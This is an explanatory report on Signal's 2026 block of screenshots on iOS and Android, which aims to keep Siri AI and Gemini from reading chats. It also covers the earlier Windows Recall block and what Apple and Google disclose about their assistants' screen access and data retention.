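# Signal's November 2026 screenshot block against AI agents

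## What Signal announced and the background to it

Signal is an encrypted messaging app with many millions of users, run by the nonprofit Signal Technology Foundation. On 20 November 2026 its president, Meredith Whittaker, announced in the blog post *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (2026) that the app would begin to block screenshots on phones. The block is meant to keep out the AI assistants that Apple and Google now build into iOS and Android. These assistants can read the screen to answer questions and carry out tasks, and Whittaker writes that they capture Signal chats in the process. Blocking screenshots prevents this capture, but it also stops the phone's owner from taking them, which is the effect users are most likely to notice.

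### What changed on each platform

The effect of the next update depended on the user's device. On iPhones running iOS 27, the version that introduced Siri AI, the block is on by default. Rudra (2026) reports in *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri* that Signal 8.37 and later have a new setting, Block Siri AI, which prevents screenshots and screen recordings inside the app and hides Signal in the App Switcher, the thumbnail view for moving between apps. Anyone who tries to take a screenshot gets a message with several choices, including turning the setting off or pausing it for ten minutes. *Signal Blocks iPhone Screenshots by Default* (Levytam, 2026) also reports the ten-minute pause.

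After the matching Android update (8.35.1 or later), screenshots keep working until Signal detects an AI assistant trying to read its screen. The app then turns on a setting called Screen security, which blocks all screenshots of Signal on that phone until the user turns it off, which they can do from a prompt. Screen security existed before the announcement. Signal's help page, *Screen Security*, describes it as a setting that users could turn on themselves to hide the app's preview in the app switcher and prevent screenshots on their own phone. The Android app now turns it on without asking first. Users who don't want to rely on detection can still turn it on by hand.

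Signal treats the two systems differently because phone makers ship their own versions of Android. On many of them, though not on Google's Pixel phones, Signal cannot reliably detect an attempted screenshot once screenshots are off. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), a news article that draws on Signal's post and its code, explains that with a permanent block, screenshots would fail silently and users would not know why. Signal therefore chose to watch for assistants instead. *Signal blocks Siri AI and Gemini from reading your chats* (VPNLab editorial team, 2026) gives the same account and adds that, as a result, a phone on which Signal cannot detect an assistant gets no automatic protection.

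The Mac app does not get the block. In the main text of the post, Whittaker says that operating system makers give developers no easy way to restrict AI access without drastic damage to the ordinary use of an app. Pogorelec (2026), in *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, reports a more basic obstacle, which is that Apple provides no documented tools that would let Signal reliably block screenshots on a Mac. According to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*, the protection that macOS does offer covers continuous screen recording, whereas most agents take screenshots. Signal advises people on macOS 27 to open the computer's Siri settings and add Signal to Excluded Apps, a list of apps that Siri may not read. Each user has to find and change this Apple setting themselves.

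On phones, at least, the block visibly changes screenshots. When Pogorelec took one inside the app, on a device that the article does not identify, the image showed the Signal logo on a white background and no message text. This confirms that an ordinary screenshot contains no messages, but it does not test what Siri AI or Gemini can still see.

On Android, Signal watches for AI assistants without any action by the user, but it blocks screenshots only after detecting one. Many headlines left out this condition, including Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* (Shanklin, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, and TechSpot's later *Signal now blocks screenshots by default* (2026). *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* (Smalley, 2026) opened by reporting that Signal would block screenshots by default on both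 companies' systems, and mentioned the detection of assistants only further down. *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, told users of both systems that the protection was on by default and that they only needed to update the app, which is half right for Android. *Signal is blocking screenshots* (Keverenge, 2026) correctly explained the difference between the two systems within hours of Signal's post, and *Signal protège l'écran des conversations* (Aubard, 2026) told French readers that Signal blocks captures "dans certaines conditions" (under certain conditions).

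Users can turn the protection off on either kind of phone. Whittaker warns that doing so could expose their contacts' messages to AI agents along with their own. Signal also calls the remedy incomplete, according to *Signal Restricts Screenshots To Block Gemini, Siri AI From Reading Messages* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle.

### What encryption protects, and where it stops

Signal is known for its end-to-end encryption, which only the devices in a conversation can undo, so neither the network nor the messaging service can read the messages. Journalists and politicians often use the app for this reason (Fortune, 2025). It is increasingly popular in Europe and the United States as an alternative to other messaging services, according to the World Economic Forum's *Privacy is 'the most valuable right of all', says Signal's president* (2025).

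Suppose that Ana uses Signal to send Ben the address of a meeting. While she types, the address appears on her screen as readable text. When she presses send, the app on her phone encrypts the message with keys that only the devices in the conversation hold. The encrypted data travels over a mobile or Wi-Fi network to Signal's servers, which pass it on to Ben's phone. Someone who copied the data anywhere along this route couldn't read it.

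The app on Ben's phone must decrypt the message so that he can read it. It then passes the readable text to the operating system, which displays it, because an app does not draw on the screen directly. This gives the operating system access to the same content that Ben sees. An assistant that is part of the operating system can capture an image of the screen, or the text on it, without a key. The encryption has not failed, because the app had already decrypted the message for Ben.

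Ana's phone has the same weak point because the sent message stays visible in her copy of the chat. A group of twenty people has at least twenty screens where an assistant might read the message, and Ana controls one of them. This is why Whittaker writes that capture on a single device puts the privacy of everyone in the conversation at risk. According to Whittaker, the captured content then goes to whatever local database or remote server the assistant uses, and Signal can no longer control it.

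A recipient could always leak a message. Ben can photograph his screen or read the address aloud, and Signal has long told users on its help page that Screen security on one phone does not stop a screenshot on another. With an assistant, however, the message can be copied without Ben deciding to copy it. Keverenge points out that Gemini can already analyse the screen automatically, without the user first sharing a screenshot.

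Better encryption would not stop another program on the phone, such as Google's Gemini, from reading messages once they are on the screen. Signal's code is open for anyone to inspect, and researchers have examined its encryption protocol (the rules by which devices agree on keys and scramble messages) for over a decade. VPNLab reports that in November 2026, the month of the announcement, an AI from Google DeepMind helped to check the encryption code by mathematical proof. A proof of that kind covers only the scrambling and unscrambling of messages.

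### Operating-system agents and third-party agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for its user, such as ordering food or answering a message, rather than only reply to questions. To be useful on a phone, it needs access to the contents of the user's apps. It can get that access in two ways, which raise different problems for Signal.

An operating-system agent is part of the phone's or computer's own software. Siri AI is an example. Apple makes the iPhone, its operating system and the assistant, and calls the assistant's ability to use what is on the screen Onscreen Awareness. Google's counterpart on Android has several names. Whittaker refers to Gemini Intelligence and Klosowski to Intelligent Screen Context, but both link to the same Google help page, and the feature appears in Gemini's settings as Screen context. An app like Signal runs on top of the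 operating system and can use only the tools its maker provides, so whether Signal can keep such an agent out depends largely on the company that built the agent.

A third-party agent reaches other apps through permissions that the user grants. Whittaker gives Meta's Muse as an example. Many such agents, Whittaker writes, rely on the accessibility permission, which exists so that tools for people with disabilities can read and operate other programs. An operating system cannot simply remove this permission, because screen readers for blind people need it. But an agent that holds the permission can use it for other purposes, and Whittaker objects that setup screens encourage users to grant it.

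Signal directs the November measures at operating-system agents. Whittaker's only comment on agents like Muse is that there is a growing need for tools to keep them out of other apps' data.

### From May 2025 to November 2026

*By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (2025) announced an earlier screenshot block for Signal on Windows 11. It was aimed at Recall, a Microsoft feature that stores frequent screenshots so that users can search their past activity. Between that post and the announcement about phones, Apple released its new assistant and Signal's president publicly warned about agents of this kind.

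- 21 May 2025: Signal announces Screen security for its Windows app and turns it on by default on Windows 11.
- November 2025: Whittaker speaks at Slush, a technology conference in Helsinki, and says that an agent's access to Signal messages "nullifies our reason for being". Fortune reports the speech on 27 November.
- September 2026: Apple announces the arrival of Siri AI, including Onscreen Awareness.
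- October 2026: The EFF reports that iOS 27.2 lets users bar Siri AI from apps of their choice through Excluded Apps, and calls this a victory.
- 2 November 2026: Signal's developers add the Block Siri AI setting to the public code of the iPhone app, eighteen days before the announcement.
- 20 November 2026: Whittaker publishes the post on iOS 27 and Android.
- 24 November 2026: Klosowski welcomes the change on the EFF's website as "a useful new barrier".
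- 29 November 2026: The Mac app still has no block. Google still offers no list like Excluded Apps, so Android users can turn screen context off only for all apps at once.

The evidence includes product documents from Apple, Google and Signal, Signal's source code, tests and incident reports, arguments from Signal and privacy groups, and reactions from users and the press. Outsiders can check what Signal's app does by reading its code, but for the assistants they depend much more on what Apple and Google choose to publish. Whittaker writes that the documentation was so thin that Signal's developers spent months on forensic investigations of Android and iOS.

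## The 2025 block against Microsoft Recall

Whittaker describes the 2026 phone measures as similar to Signal's block against Recall on Windows 11. Signal introduced that block in May 2025, long enough ago to see how it works, what drawbacks it has for users, and how Microsoft responded.

### What Recall saves

Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds if something on it has changed. Microsoft calls these pictures snapshots. AI software on the computer then analyses the text and images in them. A user who half remembers a document or web page can type a description of it and go back to the moment when it was on the screen. Recall does not record sound or continuous video.

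Recall can keep months of snapshots. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, Windows by default sets aside 25 GB for them on a computer with 256 GB of storage, and 150 GB on one with a terabyte or more. It deletes the oldest snapshots when the space runs out. *Microsoft’s Recall feature is still threat to privacy despite recent tweaks*, an article by the ad-blocker maker AdGuard, cites Microsoft's estimate that 25 GB holds about three months of snapshots. It adds that Recall captures "disappearing" messages, which apps like Signal delete after a set time. A message that Ana set to vanish after an hour could therefore stay in Ben's snapshots for weeks.

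Microsoft says that it cannot view the snapshots and that they never leave the computer unless the user exports them, an option it offers only in Europe. Recall runs only on Copilot+ PCs, which are newer computers with a chip for running AI models.

### From announcement to release

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024. The first version was on by default and, according to AdGuard, stored captured data in plain text, so any program with enough access to the computer could read it. Security experts and the public objected at once. Neowin's *Windows 11 Recall will fail to capture Signal chats* reports that Microsoft postponed the planned June launch and reworked the feature. Volunteers began testing Recall in November 2024, and on 25 April 2025 Microsoft began releasing it to owners of Copilot+ PCs.

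The new version was considerably safer. Recall now saves nothing until the user turns it on. Windows encrypts the snapshots and requires users to verify their identity before viewing them. A filter, on by default, is meant to leave out passwords, card numbers and national ID numbers. On employer-managed computers, Recall is absent unless an administrator allows it, and even then only the employee can turn on saving. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* still called the feature a preview in July 2026, more than a year after the general release date listed on the company's developer page.

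AdGuard acknowledged these improvements but still found problems. After the first setup, a PIN was enough to open Recall, and researchers had found card details that slipped past the filter. Signal was not among the apps that Recall excluded by default.

Making Recall optional also gives the other people in a chat no choice about whether it saves their messages. If Ben turns it on, his computer saves Ana's messages too.

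### How Signal Desktop keeps its window out of screenshots

Signal used a function that has been part of Windows since Windows 7. IOActive's *The DRM Flag That Isn’t DRM*, an analysis by a security company, explains how it works:

1. Signal Desktop calls the function, SetWindowDisplayAffinity, to mark its window as one that may appear only on a monitor.
2. A part of Windows called the Desktop Window Manager combines all the open windows into one picture and sends it to the monitor. Signal's window is in this picture, so the user sees the chats as usual.
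3. When a program asks for a copy of the screen, the Desktop Window Manager prepares a separate picture for it and leaves out the contents of the marked window.
4. The program receives this second picture. Depending on which version of the mark the app has chosen, it shows an empty rectangle in place of the window or no window at all.

Recall takes its snapshots through the same general Windows functions as other screenshot tools. The mark works on every program that uses those functions, so Recall receives the picture without the chats. A user who presses Print Screen gets the same result, as do the other people on a video call when someone shares their screen.

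jlund, the Signal developer Joshua Lund, calls the mark a DRM flag. DRM, or digital rights management, is technology that stops people from copying films and other copyrighted works, and Lund compares the result to the blank image that Windows users get when they try to take a screenshot of a film. Lund enjoyed the reversal, writing that this was DRM that works "for you (not against you)". The term comes from Microsoft, whose advice to makers of remote-desktop programs uses it for the same function.

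Elsewhere, though, Microsoft's technical reference, *SetWindowDisplayAffinity function (winuser.h)*, says that unlike DRM or a security feature, the function does not guarantee protection, since someone could still photograph the screen. Microsoft's *How do I make it more difficult for somebody to take a screenshot ...* (2013) had already described it to developers as "just an obstacle, not a security measure". IOActive explains that streaming services with strong copy protection decrypt their video inside protected hardware, where ordinary software cannot reach the picture. Signal's chats, by contrast, are in ordinary memory, and Windows only omits them from the screen captures it provides.

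The block is enough against Recall, which captures the screen through the normal Windows functions. It would not stop a determined attacker who could already run programs on the computer. IOActive considers Signal's use of the function defensible for this reason and notes that Signal never presented it as a general protection.

### Why Signal had no narrower tool

Signal wanted to keep its chats out of Recall but did not object to screenshots in general. Windows already had a way to do this, but only for web browsers. When someone opens a private browsing window, the browser can mark whatever goes into it as private. Recall then skips the window, while ordinary screenshots of it still work.

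According to Microsoft's guidance for browser developers, the setting affects Recall only if the app has registered with Windows as a program that opens web addresses. Browsers routinely do this, but to use the setting, a messaging app would have to offer itself to users as a way to open websites. Lund objected that private messages deserve at least as much caution as a private browser window.

Employers also have a more precise tool in data-loss-prevention software, which many organisations run to check that confidential material stays where it should. Microsoft's *Recall DLP Provider API* explains that Recall can check with this software before it captures anything. If the software flags a window, Recall removes that window and keeps the rest of the snapshot. Microsoft can evidently exclude a single window from Recall without disabling screenshots. It has offered that ability to browsers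 and employers, but not to the developers of other apps.

Users can also exclude an app by adding it to a list in Recall's settings. This is weak protection for Signal because it depends on everyone in a conversation knowing about the list. If Ana messages Ben, she cannot add Signal to the list on his computer. A block that is on by default in Ben's copy of Signal protects her messages there unless he turns it off.

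### The costs Signal named

Lund acknowledged that some accessibility software, such as screen readers and magnifiers for people with impaired vision, may not work properly when an app blocks screen capture. Lund also wrote that people have many legitimate reasons to take a screenshot of a chat. Signal therefore made the setting easy to turn off. To prevent users from doing so by accident, it warns them that Windows may capture Signal's contents and requires them to confirm the choice. On its help page, Signal advises users to turn Recall off, or add Signal to Recall's list of excluded apps, before they disable the setting.

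These drawbacks affect far more people than Recall does. SecurityWeek's *Signal Adds Screenshot-Blocker to Thwart ‘Windows Recall’* reported that the block was on by default for every Windows 11 user. Many of those users have computers that cannot run Recall, and many who can run it have probably never turned it on. They still can't take screenshots of Signal unless they change the setting. In return, their contacts' computers have the same default.

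Lund expected worse to come, warning in the post that AI agents with "pervasive permissions" and poor security could break down the barrier between apps and the operating system. Lund called on companies that ship such agents to let developers deny the agents access to sensitive content, and added that an AI model is not safe just because it runs on the user's own computer, since with enough access it could go through the user's files to build an advertising profile. Lund also wrote that Signal would have to stop supporting any operating system that was no longer suitable for private apps.

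### What Microsoft and other apps did next

Microsoft has not given developers the tool that Signal asked for. In March 2026, Microsoft still told makers of ordinary apps, on its page for developers, to keep content out of Recall by blocking all screen capture with the same function that Signal uses. IOActive also wrote in its 2026 analysis that home computers have no separate opt-out for apps. When Whittaker complained in November about the lack of such tools, she named Microsoft along with Apple and Google. Microsoft declined to comment when Smalley asked about Signal's announcement.

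Microsoft has not tried to defeat the block, and it recommends the method Signal used in its documentation for developers. Signal's help page still lists the setting as on by default. Developers can keep an app out of Recall this way, but only if users give up taking screenshots of it.

Two other companies took steps against Recall in July 2025. The first was Brave, which makes the Brave web browser. In *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default*, Sahib, who leads Brave's work on privacy and security, credits Signal as part of the inspiration. Because Brave is a browser, it could use the narrower tool. From version 1.81, it marks every tab as private in Windows, so Recall skips them all while ordinary screenshots and screen readers keep working. Users who want Recall can turn it back on in Brave's settings. Sahib was especially concerned about people with abusive partners, since a stored record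 of everything they looked at could expose them. Sahib asked Microsoft to offer the same option to all developers who care about privacy.

Techweez's *AdGuard Becomes the Latest App to Block Microsoft's Recall* (2025) reported in late July that AdGuard had added a setting called Disable Windows Recall. Signal and Brave each protect only their own windows, but AdGuard's setting is meant to stop Windows from capturing any of the user's screen activity. It turns on when the user enables the program's Tracking Protection. The setting helps people who already distrust Recall enough to install such a program, but it doesn't affect the computers of the people they write to.

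Brave's example is the more useful one for judging Signal's complaint. Both apps set out to block Recall on Windows, about two months apart. Only Signal had to disable screenshots, because Microsoft restricts which apps may use the privacy setting.

Microsoft has begun to test a more limited product than Recall. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* reported in October 2026 on Context Vault, an app with a similar AI search. Users have to install it from Microsoft's store and add material to it by hand, and it takes no automatic screenshots. Such a tool would pose much less risk to a messaging app. Recall remains available, however, and the article does not connect the new app with Signal's block.

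### What the precedent suggests about Apple and Google

The Windows case shows that an app can hold off a feature like Recall for at least a year and a half with a general screenshot block. It also shows that such a block does not force the operating system's maker to build something better, even with wide press coverage and other companies joining in. Microsoft made large changes to Recall before Signal acted, in response to a public outcry that threatened the product's launch. By May 2025 it had a version it was willing to release, and Signal's workaround did Microsoft very little harm.

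This is a reason not to expect a quick solution on phones, though not a strong one, because it is a single case and Microsoft has not explained why it kept the narrower setting for browsers. Recall is also an optional archive on a limited range of computers, while Apple and Google are building their assistants into the ordinary use of a phone. They may be less willing than Microsoft to let apps refuse access, but they may also have more to lose if a popular app responds by blocking its users' screenshots.

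Apple's Excluded Apps list already lets users keep Siri out of an app without losing screenshots. Microsoft had given Recall users a comparable list by the time of Signal's 2025 block, but did nothing more for ordinary apps. Whittaker is "cautiously optimistic" because Google and Apple are among the companies now talking to Signal about how their systems should treat private apps. The post reports no such talks with Microsoft.

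## What Apple and Google say their assistants can read

The assistants that Apple and Google describe in their own documents mostly read the screen after the user has asked for something, although the request need not mention the screen. Recall, by contrast, runs whether or not anyone asks it a question. Whittaker's November post could suggest something like Recall, because it refers to agents that "scan" the screen and to data that is "captured, stored". Apple promises that its AI servers keep none of the screen content afterwards, while Google by default stores a history of what people do with Gemini.

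### What Siri AI reads

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI on 8 June and named two abilities that matter for private chats: personal context understanding, which lets the assistant draw on messages, emails and photos, and Onscreen Awareness. Apple began releasing Siri AI with iOS 27 on 14 September.

Onscreen Awareness starts when the user makes a request. If Ben has Ana's message with the meeting address open in Signal and asks Siri how long it will take to get there, Siri AI can use the address on the screen to answer. This description comes from *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (anoni.net community, 2026), which draws on Apple's release notes and the EFF's guidance.

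Apple publishes much less about what the assistant takes from the screen. Its privacy notice for Apple Intelligence, the company's name for its AI features, has the same date as Siri AI's release but does not mention Onscreen Awareness. In the notice, Apple writes only that the software uses information "across your apps" and identifies the data a model needs for the task. This leaves open whether Siri receives a picture of the whole screen or just text, and whether it also receives the rest of Ana's messages or only the address.

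After the upgrade to iOS 27, Siri AI indexes the phone's contents without being asked so that it can search them later. This can take several days, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*, a review of the beta version. The reviewer typed the name of a television series and got the episode most recently watched in another company's app. But Siri found delivery messages in Apple's Mail app and not in Gmail, so the index evidently did not cover every app equally well. An older notice, Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, lists information "donated or contributed by other installed apps" among the material for Siri's suggestions. If the new index works the same way, it would contain Signal messages only if Signal supplied them, and reading the screen would be the more important way for Siri to access them.

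Apple Intelligence also ranks notifications by priority automatically, using a model that Apple says runs on the phone. A Signal notification that shows message text could therefore pass through an AI model before Ben asks for anything, though by Apple's account the text stays on his phone.

Users can also open Siri more easily than before, perhaps without meaning to. *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026) explains that Apple has merged Siri with Spotlight, the phone's search function, so someone who pulls down on the screen to look for a contact now opens Siri as well.

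### Where Apple processes a request and what it keeps

In many cases a model on the phone processes the whole request. When a request needs more computing power, the phone may send it to Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers that Apple runs for this purpose. Apple writes that these servers use the data only to fulfil the request and retain none of it, and that Apple has no access to the data.

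Apple may still collect some information about the request, such as its approximate size, the features involved and the time it took. The company says that this information contains none of the request's content and that Apple cannot link it to a person's account. If users have agreed to share Device Analytics, Apple may also collect aggregated trends about the content that Apple Intelligence processes.

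According to anoni.net, the screen doesn't show Ben whether his question about the address stayed on the phone or went to a server. He can check afterwards if he has turned on the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report, a log in the privacy settings of requests that left the phone. Ana has no such log for the messages she sent Ben.

Outsiders can check part of Apple's promise because the company invites researchers to inspect Private Cloud Compute. But in June 2026, Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* reported that Apple had not yet opened the new Siri's "hybrid cloud arrangement" to the same inspection, so users largely had to take the company's word for that part. There is a separate dispute over whether confidential computing servers like these are good enough for encrypted messages at all.

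Apple is less clear about what happens to conversations with Siri. Under its older Siri notice, from February 2026, Apple may keep transcripts for up to two years to improve its products. It stores them under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and may review a small share of them. That notice predates Siri AI, and Apple does not say in the September notice whether the same rule covers the new assistant. Siri AI also has an app for returning to past conversations, so some record remains after the request, but the September notice has no time limit for that record either.

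### Excluded Apps

For the first six weeks after the release, iPhone owners could not stop Onscreen Awareness from reading individual apps. According to anoni.net, owners could turn off an app's setting for showing content in search, which limited part of Siri's access, or turn off Siri AI altogether. App developers could not block the feature either.

MacRumors' *Prevent Siri and Search From Accessing Specific iPhone Apps* (2026) reports that Apple replaced the older App Access controls with a single list, Excluded Apps, in iOS 27.2 on 26 October. The user opens Siri in the phone's settings, taps Excluded Apps and adds the apps that Siri, Search and suggestions may not use. On 1 December, *The underrated iOS setting that lets you exclude apps from Siri* (Evans, 2026) recommended the list for sensitive work emails and plans for surprise parties.

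Excluding an app removes some conveniences. A person who excludes Apple's Messages app can no longer have Siri AI read messages aloud or reply to them. If Ben excludes Signal, he can't ask Siri about Ana's address while it is on his screen, so he has to copy it into a map himself. The app's content may also disappear from the phone's search results. anoni.net infers this from the wording of Apple's release notes, which do not list what still works after an exclusion.

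The EFF had asked for this kind of control, even if it meant losing some features. *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (Klosowski, 2026) explains that many AI features rely on cloud processing, so content from a secure messaging app may leave the phone without the user knowing. If Siri AI cannot read an excluded app at all, it cannot send that app's content off the phone.

No app is on the list by default, however. The update that introduced the list, iOS 27.2, also let Siri AI draw on photos attached in Messages, voicemails, the names of people invited to calendar events, and Safari's history and reading list. Someone who installed the update and never opened the new menu gave Siri AI more access than before.

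### How Gemini comes to read the screen

Google explains the first steps more fully than Apple does. Google's *Use screen actions to chat with the Gemini mobile app*, in a version from May 2026, describes this sequence:

1. The user opens Gemini on top of another app, with a gesture or by saying "Hey Google".
2. Gemini may show suggestions above its chat box, such as "Ask about…".
3. When the user taps a suggestion, Gemini uploads what is on the screen, or the file that is open.
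4. Most suggestions submit this content at once. "Ask about…" waits for the user to write a question first. Users can change either behaviour.

With screen context turned on, the user does not have to tap a suggestion, because Google writes that Gemini can "infer" from a question when it should use what is on the screen. Android Authority's *Gemini stops making you manually hit 'Ask about screen'* (2025) reported the change in December 2025. Google's example question mentions the screen, but the feature would be of little use if it worked only for such questions. If Ben has Ana's message open and asks Gemini how to get there, Gemini may read the chat.

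The May page lists two switches for screen context: "Use text from screen", which covers the words, and "Use screenshot", which covers an image of the display. The EFF's October instructions, as anoni.net summarises them, name a single option, "Use screen and app data", so Google may have merged the two since May. That option can't be set for each app, so Ben cannot let Gemini read web pages and keep it out of Signal.

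Google does not say on the help page whether screen context is on by default. Android Authority wrote that people with privacy concerns could disable it, which suggests that it is. Google also does not explain there how Gemini chooses its suggestions. They appear before the user taps anything, and some depend on what kind of page or file is open, so the software must examine something about the screen by then, though it might need only the name of the app.

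Google also offers screen automation, a test feature that lets Gemini operate apps to book a ride or order food. In June 2026, it was limited to selected apps on a few new phones, according to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*.

### Connected Apps and notifications

Gemini can also get information without using the screen. Users choose which apps and services it may work with under Connected Apps in Gemini's settings. Signal does not support this connection and so is not listed there, which means Gemini can't fetch a Signal chat the way it might look something up in a connected app.

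Notifications offer a way around this. Connected Apps includes Device Assistance, which 9to5Google identifies as the new name for Utilities. It lets Gemini handle incoming messages, as well as set timers, switch on the torch and do similar tasks. Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* suggests requests such as "Read my messages" or asking to hear everything from one contact word for word. Gemini summarises long messages unless the user asks for the full text. It cannot read out voice, image or video messages.

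Gemini can also read Signal's notifications, according to an EFF article that predates Siri AI. If Ana's message appears in a notification on Ben's phone, Gemini can read it even though it has no connection to Signal. Ben has to ask it to, and the Google app needs Android's permission to read notifications.

The EFF thinks that most people have Device Assistance on, because Gemini needs it even to set a timer, but that doesn't mean most people let Gemini read their notifications. In the May version of its help page, Google writes that the feature can run without the extra permissions and explains how to withdraw notification access in Android's settings. A user who did this should keep the timers and lose only the reading of messages. But the permission covers notifications from all apps, so here too Google gives Ben no way to turn off access for Signal alone.

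### What Google keeps

When a user taps a suggestion about the screen, the content leaves the phone, a step Google describes with the word "upload". Apple says it cannot see content sent to Private Cloud Compute, but Google does not offer the same assurance for the content it receives.

Google then stores a history of the user's activity in Gemini by default. According to the EFF article, this record was permanent unless the user changed the setting, human reviewers could see it, and Google used it to train its products. A Which? guide to these settings explains that users can stop the saving, delete the history or have Google delete older entries automatically. Even with the history off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours, "to respond to you and help keep Gemini safe". The EFF noted that Google's promise not to review these chats or use them to improve its models is a company policy, with no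 technical barrier to enforce it.

Google's page about screen context does not state how long Google keeps the screenshots Gemini reads to answer a question, or the text from them. It refers readers to Google's general privacy pages. If Google treats the screenshots and text as part of the chat, Ana's address could stay in Ben's history until he deletes it.

Even less information is available about notifications. The EFF found nothing in Google's documentation about what the company collects from them. When the group asked, Google replied that it "builds technical data protections that safeguard user data" and gives users tools to control Gemini. The EFF took this general answer to mean that no technical barrier prevents Google from seeing notification text once a user has allowed access.

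### Who has these assistants

Many iPhones that can run iOS 27 cannot run Siri AI. It needs an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any model from the iPhone 16 on, according to Apple's release notes as iClarified (2026) reproduced them. *Siri AI is available on newer Apple devices only* (Christoffel, 2026) lists the compatible iPads, Macs and other devices. Siri AI worked only in English at first, and Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on 26 October. Apple does not offer Siri AI in mainland China, where it says it is still working through regulatory requirements.

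Google's screen context feature worked only in English in May 2026, but its help page gives instructions for Android phones and tablets without naming particular models. Screen automation had much tighter limits in June, when it was available only to adults in the United States or Korea with a Pixel 10 or Galaxy S26.

iPhone and iPad owners in the European Union do not have Siri AI at all. In Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the company blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology companies to open parts of their systems to competitors. Apple argues that regulators read the law as giving any rival assistant the same deep access as Siri AI, including the ability to read and send messages, without adequate safeguards. It proposed an intermediary program, Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants would reach the same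 features. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce this program over 18 months, and it says that the European Commission refused.

The EU answered that withholding Siri AI was Apple's own decision, as TechNews' *DMA 法害 Siri AI 無法在歐盟推出？* (2026) reported two days after the announcement. The Commission later published questions and answers, which *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) found gave a rather different account from Apple's. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, and Apple's Tim Cook discussed the matter by video on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). Apple's support pages still listed Siri AI as unavailable on EU iPhones in early November, and no news of an agreement had appeared by early December.

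In its case against the Commission, Apple warns that attackers can hijack AI systems with broad access to a device and use them to steal personal data. Signal makes a similar case against Apple. Apple's warning is about other companies' assistants, and it regards its own as safe.

The dispute also leaves Signal users in the EU with Siri AI on the Mac, where Signal has no screenshot block, but not on the iPhone, where it has one. If Signal's default applies to every iPhone with iOS 27, EU users for now lose the ability to take screenshots in Signal without gaining protection from Siri AI, unless they or their contacts use a phone from outside the region.

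### How well the documents support Signal's wording

Whittaker's word "scan" fits Gemini better than Siri AI. Google writes that Gemini "automatically checks your screen" when a question seems to call for it. For Siri AI, the automatic work the sources describe is indexing the phone's contents and sorting notifications. Neither company describes an assistant that watches the screen continuously, so the documents don't support reading "scan" in that sense.

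Apple and Google don't rule it out either. Apple does not describe how Onscreen Awareness captures content, and Google does not explain how it generates its suggestions. Whittaker complains about this lack of documentation, and Signal's investigation of the two systems may have found behaviour that the companies do not mention.

Whittaker's claim that data is stored is accurate for Google, at least for the chats. Apple says Private Cloud Compute doesn't store data, but Whittaker's claim also covers databases on the phone, and Siri AI keeps an index and past conversations. As with Recall, this could preserve information from a disappearing message. If Ben asks Siri about Ana's address before the message containing it disappears, and Siri's answer repeats the address, it may stay in his saved conversation.

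## How the block works, according to Signal's code

Signal responds to both assistants by keeping its own window out of screen captures. The most important pieces of its public code for this are the iPhone app change from 2 November 2026, "Add 'Block Siri AI' setting to Settings > Privacy", and an Android file that handles assistant detection, AssistantScreenSecurityObserver.kt. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*, an article by the anoni.net community, draws on both but covers how the settings behave more than the programming behind them. The programming has to be worked out from developer documentation and Android's source code.

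### How an iPhone app stays out of a screenshot

iOS assembles the picture on an iPhone's display from layers that each app supplies. For a screenshot, it can leave some of those layers out. The familiar case is a password field, which looks empty in a screenshot even when the user has typed something into it. Developers discovered that they could put an entire screen inside a field of this kind. The user then sees everything as usual, while a screenshot shows only what lies behind the field.

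anoni.net does not say whether Signal uses this trick or another technique. The trick would fit the screenshot that Pogorelec took, which showed the Signal logo on a white background, as if the app had placed a logo behind the hidden chat. It would also suggest that Pogorelec used an iPhone, because Android's block normally produces a blank image or no image at all.

When someone leaves an app, iOS saves a picture of it as a thumbnail for the App Switcher, and that picture includes the open chat unless the app covers it first. Anyone who then opened the switcher could photograph or capture the thumbnail. Before the November update, Signal had an optional iPhone setting, Hide Screen in App Switcher, that covered the text with a blue screen showing the logo. Block Siri AI, which is on by default, now hides the thumbnail too.

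Signal limits the new default to iOS 27. Whittaker's post does not state the reason, but Siri AI arrived with that version. On earlier versions, the block would stop users from taking screenshots when there was no Siri AI to block. Klosowski also counts Visual Intelligence among Apple's screen-reading features. It could already analyse the screen in iOS 26, but only after the user had taken a screenshot for it.

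According to both Rudra and anoni.net, the block depends on the iOS version, and neither mentions a check on whether the phone can run Siri AI. If there is no such check, Signal also blocks screenshots on the standard iPhone 15, which can't run Siri AI.

### Ben asks Siri about the chat

Suppose Ben has an iPhone with Siri AI and hasn't changed Signal's settings. Ana has sent him the address of a meeting. With the chat open, he asks Siri how long it will take to get there.

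When Siri AI tries to read the screen, iOS gives it a capture without Signal's content. The assistant can't get the address from that capture, so it has to ask Ben where he is going or guess from other information it has about him. Ana's message stays visible to Ben the whole time. Because the block was on before he called up Siri, even the first capture leaves out the messages.

All of this assumes that Siri AI reads the screen the same way a screenshot does. Whittaker writes as though it does, but Apple's documents don't confirm it. If iOS also sent Siri the screen's text another way, a screenshot block might not stop that.

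Ben may not learn that Siri tried and failed to take a screenshot. Signal shows its message when a person attempts a screenshot, but neither Rudra nor anoni.net reports that the message appears when Siri attempts one.

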